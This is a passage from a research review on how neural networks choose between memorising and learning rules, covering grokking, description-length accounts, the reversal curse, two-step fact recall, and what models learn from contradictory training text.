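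The critical number of training examples seems to depend on where training starts. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70 per cent accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. The Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on where training started. The networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss, so those trained from scratch had apparently settled on a worse solution.

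The biggest gap in the theory, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't explain why grokking can happen without weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also has a bias like that of weight decay, but weaker. Their theory still has strong support for networks trained with weight decay, because few people would have expected ungrokking without the theory.

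### Two basins with different learning coefficients

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains grokking with the learning coefficient λ instead of efficiency. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula gives the one with the lower λ a higher posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed.

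The evidence for their account is the measured curve, because the formulas they derived for λ don't show that the generalising solution has the lower value. For their network with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give between about 2,800 and 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising. The comparison is uneven, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, while the generalising formula treats all the hidden units as contributing independently. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer units, but it would have to use fewer than about 340 for its λ to fall below even the upper figure for memorising.

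The free energy formula doesn't explain ungrokking by itself either. When the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data perfectly, the formula favours the one with the lower λ at every dataset size. A network would return to memorising only if the λ of the memorising solution depended on how many examples it had to store. Cullen and colleagues say the timing of the switch depends on training dynamics, which they don't analyse.

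### Exceptions to the rule

Now suppose some of the answers in the training data are wrong. A sender who uses the rule must also say which examples are exceptions and give their answers. With half the table, or 6,384 examples, naming one position takes 12.6 bits and the answer takes 6.8, so an exception costs 19.4 bits. There is a cheaper way when exceptions are common, which is to encode a yes or no for every example. If a share q of the examples are exceptions, this takes

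−q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

bits per example, plus 6.8 bits for each exception's answer.

| Wrong answers (%) | Store everything (bits) | Rule, exceptions located one by one (bits) | Rule, yes or no for each example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 43,500 | 26,200 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 43,500 | 44,800 | 33,300 |
| 35 | 43,500 | 63,400 | 41,200 |

With 20 per cent wrong answers, the rule is worth learning under one code and not under the other.

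Power and colleagues gave random answers to up to 3,000 training examples. Every network eventually fitted all of its training data, and up to 1,000 of these exceptions had little effect on generalisation. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table, with random answers for 35 per cent of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and stored the exceptions. With enough weight decay, it learned only the rule, so it gave the correct answers to the corrupted examples instead of the random ones. Its accuracy was therefore close to 65 per cent on the training data and 100 per cent on new sums.

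In the experiment, the strength of the weight decay determined which of these happened. Description length doesn't determine it, because the two-part total is the same whether the exceptions are in the model or in the data part. A network that has learned the rule but stores no exceptions can give the rule's answer a probability of 0.65 and spread the rest evenly over the other 112 answers. Its total loss on the training data is then about 21,200 bits, exactly the number needed to list the exceptions under the shorter code.

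Doshi and colleagues also separated the rule from the exceptions inside the network. Only the hidden units that carry the rule have weights that rise and fall in regular waves. When the researchers removed the least regular units first, the network lost the exceptions but kept the rule, and removing the most regular units first had the opposite effect.

The pattern seems less clear in transformers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained them on four-digit additions, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. The networks first gave the correct answers even to the corrupted sums and only later learned the wrong ones, the reverse of the order in grokking. After that, a middle layer still held the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums, and the last layer replaced it with the memorised one.

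A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The correct method is to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush. A network can reproduce a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew, since the question alone determines which answer to give. But when Du and colleagues erased the information about the mentor from the network's internal values, the network became worse at producing the wrong answers too.

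This is evidence against the idea that a network stores a rule and a separate list of exceptions, because such a list would survive damage to the rule. The exceptions were separate in the network of Doshi and colleagues, possibly because it had only one hidden layer and so no earlier result to build on. Adding the description lengths of the rule and the exceptions may still give a reasonable total, but it doesn't describe how a deep network stores them.

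### Shortcuts and robust features

A network may also have to choose between two rules. Marty and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their coloured digits. For N training images, the cost of relying on a feature is

model cost + N × excess data cost

The excess code length is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible prediction. The switch from a simple, unreliable feature to a complex, reliable one comes when the extra bits needed to describe the model equal N times the reduction in excess code length.

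In one version of the task, colour predicted the label correctly in 75 per cent of images, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shape of the digit determined the label completely. If the colour rule took 20 bits to describe and the shape rule 1,000 (invented figures), the switch from colour to shape would come at 980/0.81, or about 1,200 images. In another version, the researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape was no longer fully reliable. Colour alone was useless, but a watermark showed which of two colour schemes applied, so colour and watermark together determined the label exactly. The network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns to use them.

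Trained networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes. With a noisier colour, they needed less data to switch to shape, and with a larger bank of watermarks, they needed more data to switch away from it. In the second version, more data eventually made the networks worse at recognising digits without the other cues, because they came to rely on the watermarks. The networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

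The close match in the timing of the switches is strong evidence that this trade-off determines which features small networks learn. All the networks had just two hidden layers, because each estimate of model cost requires training many networks from scratch.

### Orbits without gravity

A network trained on planetary orbits can appear not to learn Newton's law of gravitation, even though that single formula generates all the data and a preference for short descriptions might be expected to favor it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its forces were badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas found a different law of gravity in the transformer's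 outputs for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same search recovered Newton's law.

This result fits poorly with the compression account but doesn't refute it, because Newton's law isn't the only short description of the data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit is essentially an ellipse. A network can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the earlier ones, as Kepler did, without computing a force. It is unclear whether their network did this. Vafa and colleagues think it relied on a collection of shortcuts, each suited to a particular task.

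Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

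| Past positions visible | How well the force can be read from the network (R²) | How well the shape of the ellipse can be read (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 1 means that a linear formula recovers the quantity perfectly from the network's internal values. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy would therefore favor Kepler's description over Newton's. The network given two positions had to compute something close to the force, because the next position is roughly a straight-line continuation of the last two plus a correction for the force. The experiment shows that these quantities are present in the network, but not that the network uses them.

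### Can simplicity be fixed in advance?

Program length measures a rule's simplicity before training, but for some of these tables it doesn't predict whether a network will learn the rule. Power and colleagues tried the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes one short line to write. Even when trained on 95 per cent of the table, their networks memorised some 59,000 bits of answers and never generalised within the training time allowed. The experiment doesn't show whether a transformer needs very complex weights to compute this formula or training couldn't find suitable weights in time.

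Some rules can be compared in advance. To a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, subtraction modulo 96 and division modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are the same task with the symbols renamed. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division, both modulo 97, needed about the same amount of data. Operations in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does, perhaps because a transformer can easily ignore order. These predictions can be used to rank rules or treat them as equal, but not to calculate the number of bits in a rule.

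Researchers have so far had to train networks to get actual numbers. Varma and colleagues found the critical size by experiment. Marty and colleagues trained separate networks to measure how complex each feature is for a network, then used these measurements to predict which feature a network would rely on when several were available. The measurements apply only to that architecture and training method. Marty and colleagues also point out that pretraining makes later rules less complex for the network, since it has already learned some of their parts. A rule's complexity for a language model therefore changes during training.

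One could measure how many bits a rule takes to encode from the critical dataset size with correct answers, then test that measurement by predicting the share of wrong answers at which a network of the same kind no longer learns the rule. With half the addition table and the shorter code for exceptions, a rule that takes 20,000 bits should be worth learning until about 40 per cent of the answers are wrong. If it takes 10,000 bits, the limit is about 63 per cent.

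## 2023 to 2026: Which facts serve as axioms and which are derived

An addition table has one obvious rule behind it, but facts about people and places often imply one another in several directions, so there are many different sets of facts a network could store and use to derive the rest.

### Many possible sets of axioms

In logic, too, a body of truths usually follows from more than one set of axioms. A simplicity prior favors the set with the shortest description.

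Suppose a list of 1,000 people includes everyone's mother and father. (In reality, the parents of the oldest people would be missing.) Naming one person takes about 10 bits, so the 2,000 parent facts take about 20,000 bits and the 4,000 grandparent facts take about 40,000. Storing only the parent facts and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent is shorter than storing all the facts if the rule takes less than about 40,000 bits.

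But a transformer may not get the full saving, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To get from Alice to her grandmother in a single pass, it has to find Alice's father in one layer and the father's mother in a later one. If the fact about the father's mother is stored only in the early layers, the second step can't use it. The network may therefore have to store the parent facts twice, which would reduce the maximum saving from 40,000 bits to 20,000.

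A network could also start from facts other than the parent facts. If all the parents are married couples, it could store everyone's mother and each mother's husband, and derive the fathers. The mothers take 10,000 bits, and the husbands of at most 500 women take 5,000. Storing everyone's father and each father's wife takes the same number of bits.

| What the network stores | Bits, leaving out the rules |
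|---|---|
| Parents and grandparents | 60,000 |
| Parents, in two sets of layers | 40,000 |
| Parents, once | 20,000 |
| Mothers and their husbands | 15,000 |
| Fathers and their wives | 15,000 |

The last two sets tie. Frequency can break the tie if deriving a fact is slightly less reliable than looking it up. Suppose deriving a fact adds 0.1 bits of loss at each mention, and storing it takes 10 bits. After 100 mentions, storing it uses fewer bits overall. So if the text mentions fathers much more often than mothers, the network should store the fathers. If it mentions both equally often, the choice depends on training order and architectural details.

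### Facts that work in one direction

The smallest choice of this kind is between a sentence and its reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote each one in 30 different wordings, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Thirty of the facts always put the description first, and another 30 always put the name first. After training on the description-first facts, the largest model correctly answered 96.7 per cent of new questions that gave the description, but only 0.1 per cent of those that gave the name. After training on the name-first facts, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Adding 30 more facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences are reversible, made no difference.

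GPT-4 easily reverses a sentence that appears in its prompt, but has more trouble reversing facts from its training data. It named a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in the training text.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in networks they trained from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies. They also trained the networks to name half of the people from their attributes, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

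Description length can explain this result if a transformer stores facts as one-way lookups, with the name as the key. Searching by attribute then requires a second table that maps attributes to names. Naming one person in 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so a second table for everyone takes 1.66 million bits, while one for the 50,000 people in the training questions takes half that and fits the training data equally well. If the networks could search their stored biographies in either direction, a short rule would have replaced both versions of the second table, and the networks would presumably have learned it.

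Berglund and colleagues suggest how gradient descent might produce one-way storage. When a network trains on "A is B", the gradient depends on how well the network predicts B after A. The update may add information about B to the network's representation of A, but predicting B after A doesn't require adding information about A to the representation of B.

Changing what the network has to predict reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also got far better results on reversals. They attribute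 the problem's persistence in models trained on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, since most facts are rare and many therefore appear in only one order.

When a network learns "Bob is Alice's father" and "Alice is Bob's child", it usually doesn't derive either from the other. It stores whichever order the text contains, or both if the text contains both often enough.

### Stored but out of reach

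A network can also store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it in the forward direction. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person one six-sentence biography, with the sentences always in the same order. A network trained on these biographies could reproduce them almost perfectly. After further training on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the figure rose to 96.6 per cent.

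To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the network's internal values. With varied biographies, the classifier could read the employer almost perfectly before the text mentioned any attributes. With a single biography, it was right about 2 per cent of the time until just before the text named the employer. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and the university, although these were unrelated to it.

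One attribute did depend on another, because each employer had a single headquarters city. The most compact way to store these facts was to record each person's employer and each employer's city. When the employer always came first in the text, the network did link the city to the employer rather than to the person. It could then answer "which company, and where?" almost perfectly but did much worse on "where, and which company?", because it had to write the employer before it could derive the city.

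This looks like a sensible choice of axioms, but the order of the text seems to have mattered more than storing the facts compactly. When birth dates always came before birth cities, the network also partly linked the city to the date, even though that link saves no storage.

Writing an intermediate fact also helped with questions that require a simple operation on a stored fact. Allen-Zhu and Li took a network that could state nearly everyone's birth date and major, and trained it further on questions about some of the people. They assigned each of the 100 majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99. The table gives the network's accuracy on people who weren't in the training questions.

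| Question | Guessing (%) | Answering at once (%) | Writing the stored fact first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? (10,000 people in training) | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Whose major has the higher score? (50,000 people) | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the scores? (50,000 people) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

A wrong answer can therefore have different causes. The network trained on single biographies had no usable link from a person's name to their employer, so it could not derive the answer from what it had stored. The network in the table had everything it needed and could derive the answer once it wrote down the intermediate fact. Both cases count as failures on a test that requires an immediate answer.

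Recognition tests give a third result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models. The models learned to confirm a correct answer before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to confirm answers less than their ability to produce them. Recognition might offer a way around the reversal curse. A model that can't name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" could go through a list of composers and recall what each one wrote, using only forward lookups. This is feasible for 30 names but not for millions.

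### Two steps in one pass

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a network can learn to combine stored facts without writing out the intermediate steps. They compare single facts ("Barack's wife is Michelle", "Michelle was born in 1964") to axioms and combinations of them ("Barack's wife was born in 1964") to theorems. The training data contained 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities, or 40,000 single facts, and about 270,000 two-step combinations. Five per cent of the single facts were not used in any of these combinations.

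An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations of facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right, another case of grokking. But it scored zero on combinations of facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation inside the network and found the two-stage lookup that the family example assumes. The lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers use a second copy of the facts to find her birth year. Memorising everything would mean storing about 310,000 facts, while the two copies contain at most 80,000. If no training example uses a fact as a second step, storing it in the upper layers takes up space and improves no prediction. On this account, a preference for short descriptions would keep such facts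 out of the upper layers, so it predicts the failure as well as the success.

It also explains why the speed of grokking depended on the ratio of combinations to single facts and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. In modular addition, the rule takes a fixed amount of space, so its advantage over memorisation grows with the number of examples. Here most of the rule's space goes to the second copy of the facts, which grows with their number. If each fact takes the same space, two copies take less space than memorisation once combinations outnumber single facts, whatever the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues used ratios of 7.2 and above in their main runs, which therefore don't test where the threshold lies.

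In a similar experiment, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixed facts that had appeared in combinations with facts that hadn't. The network succeeded when only the first fact had never appeared in a combination, but failed when the second hadn't. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on, so answering such questions doesn't train the upper layers to look up that fact.

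Zhang and colleagues then made the network run its data through the same four layers twice. This made the facts used for the first step available for the second, and the network generalised to every kind of combination. Wang and colleagues had also improved generalisation by sharing weights between layers. The benefit may have limits, since *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that, in transformers with shared layers, grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming a circuit that generalises.

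If a task needs two facts but neither lookup depends on the other, the network should need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with comparisons, such as which of two people is older. An ordinary transformer looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, and it could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a comparison during training.

Full-sized language models have the same difficulty with new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports an experiment that taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the marriages and birthplaces of characters in an invented saga. The training data included worked two-step answers for 450 couples, and the models were tested on 243 others. They recalled the single facts, and they did well at naming the city where someone's spouse was born when they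 could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they scored no better than chance on that question.

The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50 per cent. They also forced the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into its upper ones, and the model still failed. The lower layers may retrieve the spouse in a form that the upper layers didn't learn to use. Zhang and colleagues found that two-step accuracy in their small networks rose as the representations of the same entity in different contexts became interchangeable.

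The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or when one came from ordinary pretraining. A model that had learned only that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The creator of Python probably comes up in many contexts during pretraining, and in some of them the fact may serve as a second step.

### What larger models can do without writing

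Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions that models had to answer immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the combinations.

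| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the score. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

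Larger models also do better on side-by-side lookups than on chains. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, in 85.7 per cent of cases. When it had to use such a sum as an atomic number and name the matching element, a lookup that depends on the result of the addition, it was right in only 7.3 per cent.

Training a model of moderate size doesn't reliably produce two-step recall, even when all the facts are in the prompt. A November 2026 paper in the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named other people born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of the people in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Most models scored close to that and the best reached about 50 per cent,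 but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. On one-step questions without unrelated text, every model scored at least 99 per cent.

Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty with two-step questions, because the model writes down the intermediate fact and can start the next lookup from it. It helps with reversal only if the model can reach the answer through forward lookups. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* aren't numbered, and GPT-4 gave the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for current models.

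### Facts that no document states

In the experiments so far, the text stated the facts that the network had to combine, but a network can also learn an unstated fact if it explains many stated ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances from known cities to five places with names like "City 50337". One of the five was Paris, but no training example said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, without any written reasoning.

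Description length strongly favours this kind of inference. Picking one city out of 4,000 takes 12 bits, while storing 100 distances separately, each to within about 300 kilometres, takes nearly 600. The model already has the positions of the known cities from pretraining, so the unstated fact can replace all the distances.

The models can also make this inference from noisy evidence. After training on individual coin tosses, they gave different answers depending on whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from GPT-3.5's answers which coin it had been trained on. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses.

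In another task, GPT-3.5 was finetuned only on pairs of inputs and outputs for functions such as x + 14. It could often write the function's definition and work backwards from an output to the input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it escaped the reversal curse because pretraining had already taught it how to invert functions, so it didn't need a second table. It had much more difficulty combining two of the new functions, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points. The researchers describe the ability in general as unreliable, especially for complicated patterns.

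Wang and colleagues gave each entity a value from 1 to 20 on attributes such as age, left a tenth of the values out of a network's training data, and supplied some comparisons instead. The trained network correctly compared entities with missing values 99.3 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values and used them in the same way as the stated ones. Storing a value takes 4.3 bits, while storing 50 comparisons separately takes up to 79. The network had therefore stored axioms absent from the training text and derived the comparisons from them.

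*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can also use statements from earlier training data to infer explanations for behaviour they encounter later.

### Circuits and propositions

The reversal curse refutes the combined hypothesis that a simplicity prior ranks sets of propositions and that a network can use everything that follows from the set it learns. "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" states the same proposition whichever name comes first, so under this hypothesis a network that stored it once could answer both who composed "Abyssal Melodies" and what Hawthorne composed.

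But the prior in the Bayesian account of SGD is over functions from text to predictions. The two questions are different inputs, so a function can answer one and fail on the other. In a network with one-way lookups, a function that answers both needs more weights, and the extra weights don't improve its predictions if the training text uses only one order. The failures are therefore compatible with a simplicity prior over the circuits that predict text.

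This defence would be worthless if its proponents could decide how complex each circuit is after seeing the results. The best evidence that it is more than an after-the-fact explanation comes from networks that reuse their layers. Reusing layers removes the need for a second copy of the facts without changing the facts, and these networks generalised to combinations on which ordinary transformers had failed.

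Gradient descent could also explain this without any prior. When a network reuses its layers, each update for a single fact also trains the weights that the second step uses. Guess and check could distinguish the two explanations, at least for a tiny set of facts, because it involves no gradients. If random networks that fit "A is B" also tend to answer the reversed question correctly, the reversal curse must come from the training method rather than the prior.

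The single biographies are harder to reconcile with a simplicity prior. Predicting an employer from the name alone looks simpler than predicting it from the name and four other sentences, and it fits the data equally well. Yet the network did not learn to do this after 540 passes through the text. The scores for majors are also hard to reconcile with the prior. A ranking of 100 majors takes only about 525 bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million training examples. Either using the ranking takes a far larger circuit than its length suggests, perhaps with another copy of everyone's major, or gradient descent can't find the circuit.

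## 2023 to 2026: What a network learns from contradictory statements

Real text is full of disagreement, so a theory of which facts become axioms should also predict what a network learns when its training text contains two incompatible answers to the same question.

### Reproducing the mix

Suppose 70 per cent of the sentences about a town's founding give the year as 1200, 30 per cent give it as 1250, and nothing else distinguishes them. A network that assigns the two years probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. If it assigns 1200 a probability of 0.99, its average loss rises to 2.0 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever the text says 1250. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, whichever year is correct.

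Now suppose that encyclopedias always give 1200 and travel guides always give 1250. To bring its loss down to zero, a network must learn both years and which kind of source gives each. A Bayesian predictor therefore learns this association. Treating either year as true would improve its predictions only if it helped predict other text.

A network could still favor truth if errors take more bits to describe than correct answers. In a two-part code, one rule yields every correct sum, whereas each random error needs its own entry, so a network with limited capacity might store the rule and leave out the errors. If the errors all follow one false rule that is as short as the true one, the network should have no preference. Even if errors do take more bits to describe, the network may not favor truth, because it could still learn how common errors are. Log loss is lower when it gives them the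 right total probability, spread over all the forms an error might take.

### Problems with a right and a wrong solution

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

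The usual way to score such an experiment is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and count how often the network gives the correct one a higher probability. With random errors this is misleading. Suppose a network gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among 12 possible errors, about the average number here. Each error gets only 0.04, so the correct solution wins every comparison, although the network has merely reproduced the mix. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could produce:

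share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A network that matches the frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters (millions) | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution (%) | Random errors: share against all possible errors (%) | One false rule: share, solutions of equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 71.7 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
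| 12 | 84.1 | 31.6 | 48.3 |
| 26 | 89.2 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| 86 | 87.4 | 59.0 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. A second set of problems gave almost the same result for random errors, 59.4 per cent. The smallest networks spread probability over answers they have never seen, so their low shares for the correct answer are not evidence that they prefer errors. On a related task with no errors in the training data, the smallest network gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the largest.

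When the false rule was more common than the true one, the networks followed the majority. With four false solutions for every correct one, a small network preferred the false solution in 90 per cent of pairs. (Pairwise scoring is fair here, because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.)

The 59 per cent also needs an explanation, since log loss is lowest at 50 per cent. The loss at 59 is only about 0.02 bits per problem higher, so training corrects the deviation only weakly. Part of the deviation could also come from the measure, which leaves out errors that the program can't produce. If a network without a preference put a quarter of its probability for wrong answers on such errors, it would score 57 per cent. But this is probably not the whole explanation. Krestnikov also trained two networks with four different random errors for each correct solution, where matching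 the frequencies would give 20 per cent. Leaving out the same share of errors would raise that to 25 per cent, but the networks scored 31 per cent on solutions of equal length.

Even when a network has no real preference for the truth, scattered errors in its training data make its output more likely to be correct in practice, because people usually see only one answer. The networks with 86 million parameters wrote out solutions by choosing the most probable symbol at each step. Those trained on random errors were right 52.8 per cent of the time, and those trained on a false rule were right 35.5 per cent of the time.

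Contradictory facts about individuals also remain side by side in a network. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the probability of one answer rose steadily until about the last eight layers, where probability moved to the competing answer and the prediction became less certain again. In a copy trained without the contradictions, the prediction kept becoming more certain through the last layer.

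### Long rules and predictable errors

Krestnikov originally claimed that a network favours true answers more strongly when the false ones take longer to describe, but withdrew the claim after testing it. In the test, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus an offset from a fixed table. A table of 64 offsets takes much longer to describe than a single offset, so if the claim were right, the correct answer's share would have been larger with 64. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6 per cent with one offset, 51.9 with four, 52.6 with 16 and 51.3 with 64.

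The correct answer's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when measured against only the one error in the training data. The rise came from networks that hadn't learned the table and so spread their probability over its entries, though it would have looked like strong support for the claim. An earlier experiment, which Krestnikov had presented as the main evidence, had the same flaw. Using two false rules instead of one raised the proportion of pairs won by the correct answer from 47 to 79 per cent but left its share at 48 per cent.

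The table with one offset is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer gained a small advantage over it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

Whether a network can predict the error seems to matter more than how long the rule is. In another experiment, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the wrong answer used, a pattern a network can learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share on new problems was 43.4 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent when the errors were random. The difference persisted in networks of up to 3 billion parameters.

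This apparent preference for falsehood may only reflect uncertainty, and Krestnikov grants that lower confidence in the correct answer could explain it. Krestnikov's figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43 per cent of the probability, the error that fitted the pattern had 23 per cent, and errors that didn't fit it had 33 per cent. A network that had learned both the arithmetic and the pattern would give 50 per cent each to the correct answer and the error that fitted the pattern.

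These experiments support the simplest version of the compression account, in which consistent errors persist and scattered ones weaken slightly. They count against using a false rule's length to predict how much it weakens.

### Learning which source to use

A Bayesian predictor that learns who says what should also rely more on new statements from a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions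 with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about an alias better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so it had apparently memorised both kinds about equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag.

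The effect depended on how often the tag had been right. A tag that had been right only half the time made no difference. When the tag had been right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers it had seen, which is how a strong prior about a source should behave.

The effect also weakened as the batches got larger, and it nearly disappeared when each batch contained all the data. A posterior doesn't depend on batch size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the noise from small batches favours weights at which the gradients from different examples point in similar directions. Learning a definition from the reliable source would then also improve the answers to questions about it. They can't be sure, because large batches made the model worse at everything. They also can't explain why, on one test, definitions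 with an entirely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. The effect was small, and they tested it only on artificial data.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models prompts containing conflicting documents. The models' answers favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating information from the less credible sources could reverse this.

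### Truthful and untruthful personas

Real text has too many sources for a network to learn the reliability of each one separately on every topic. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that networks group sources with similar habits into "personas". If a writer is careful about medicine, the network can then predict that the same writer will also be right about history.

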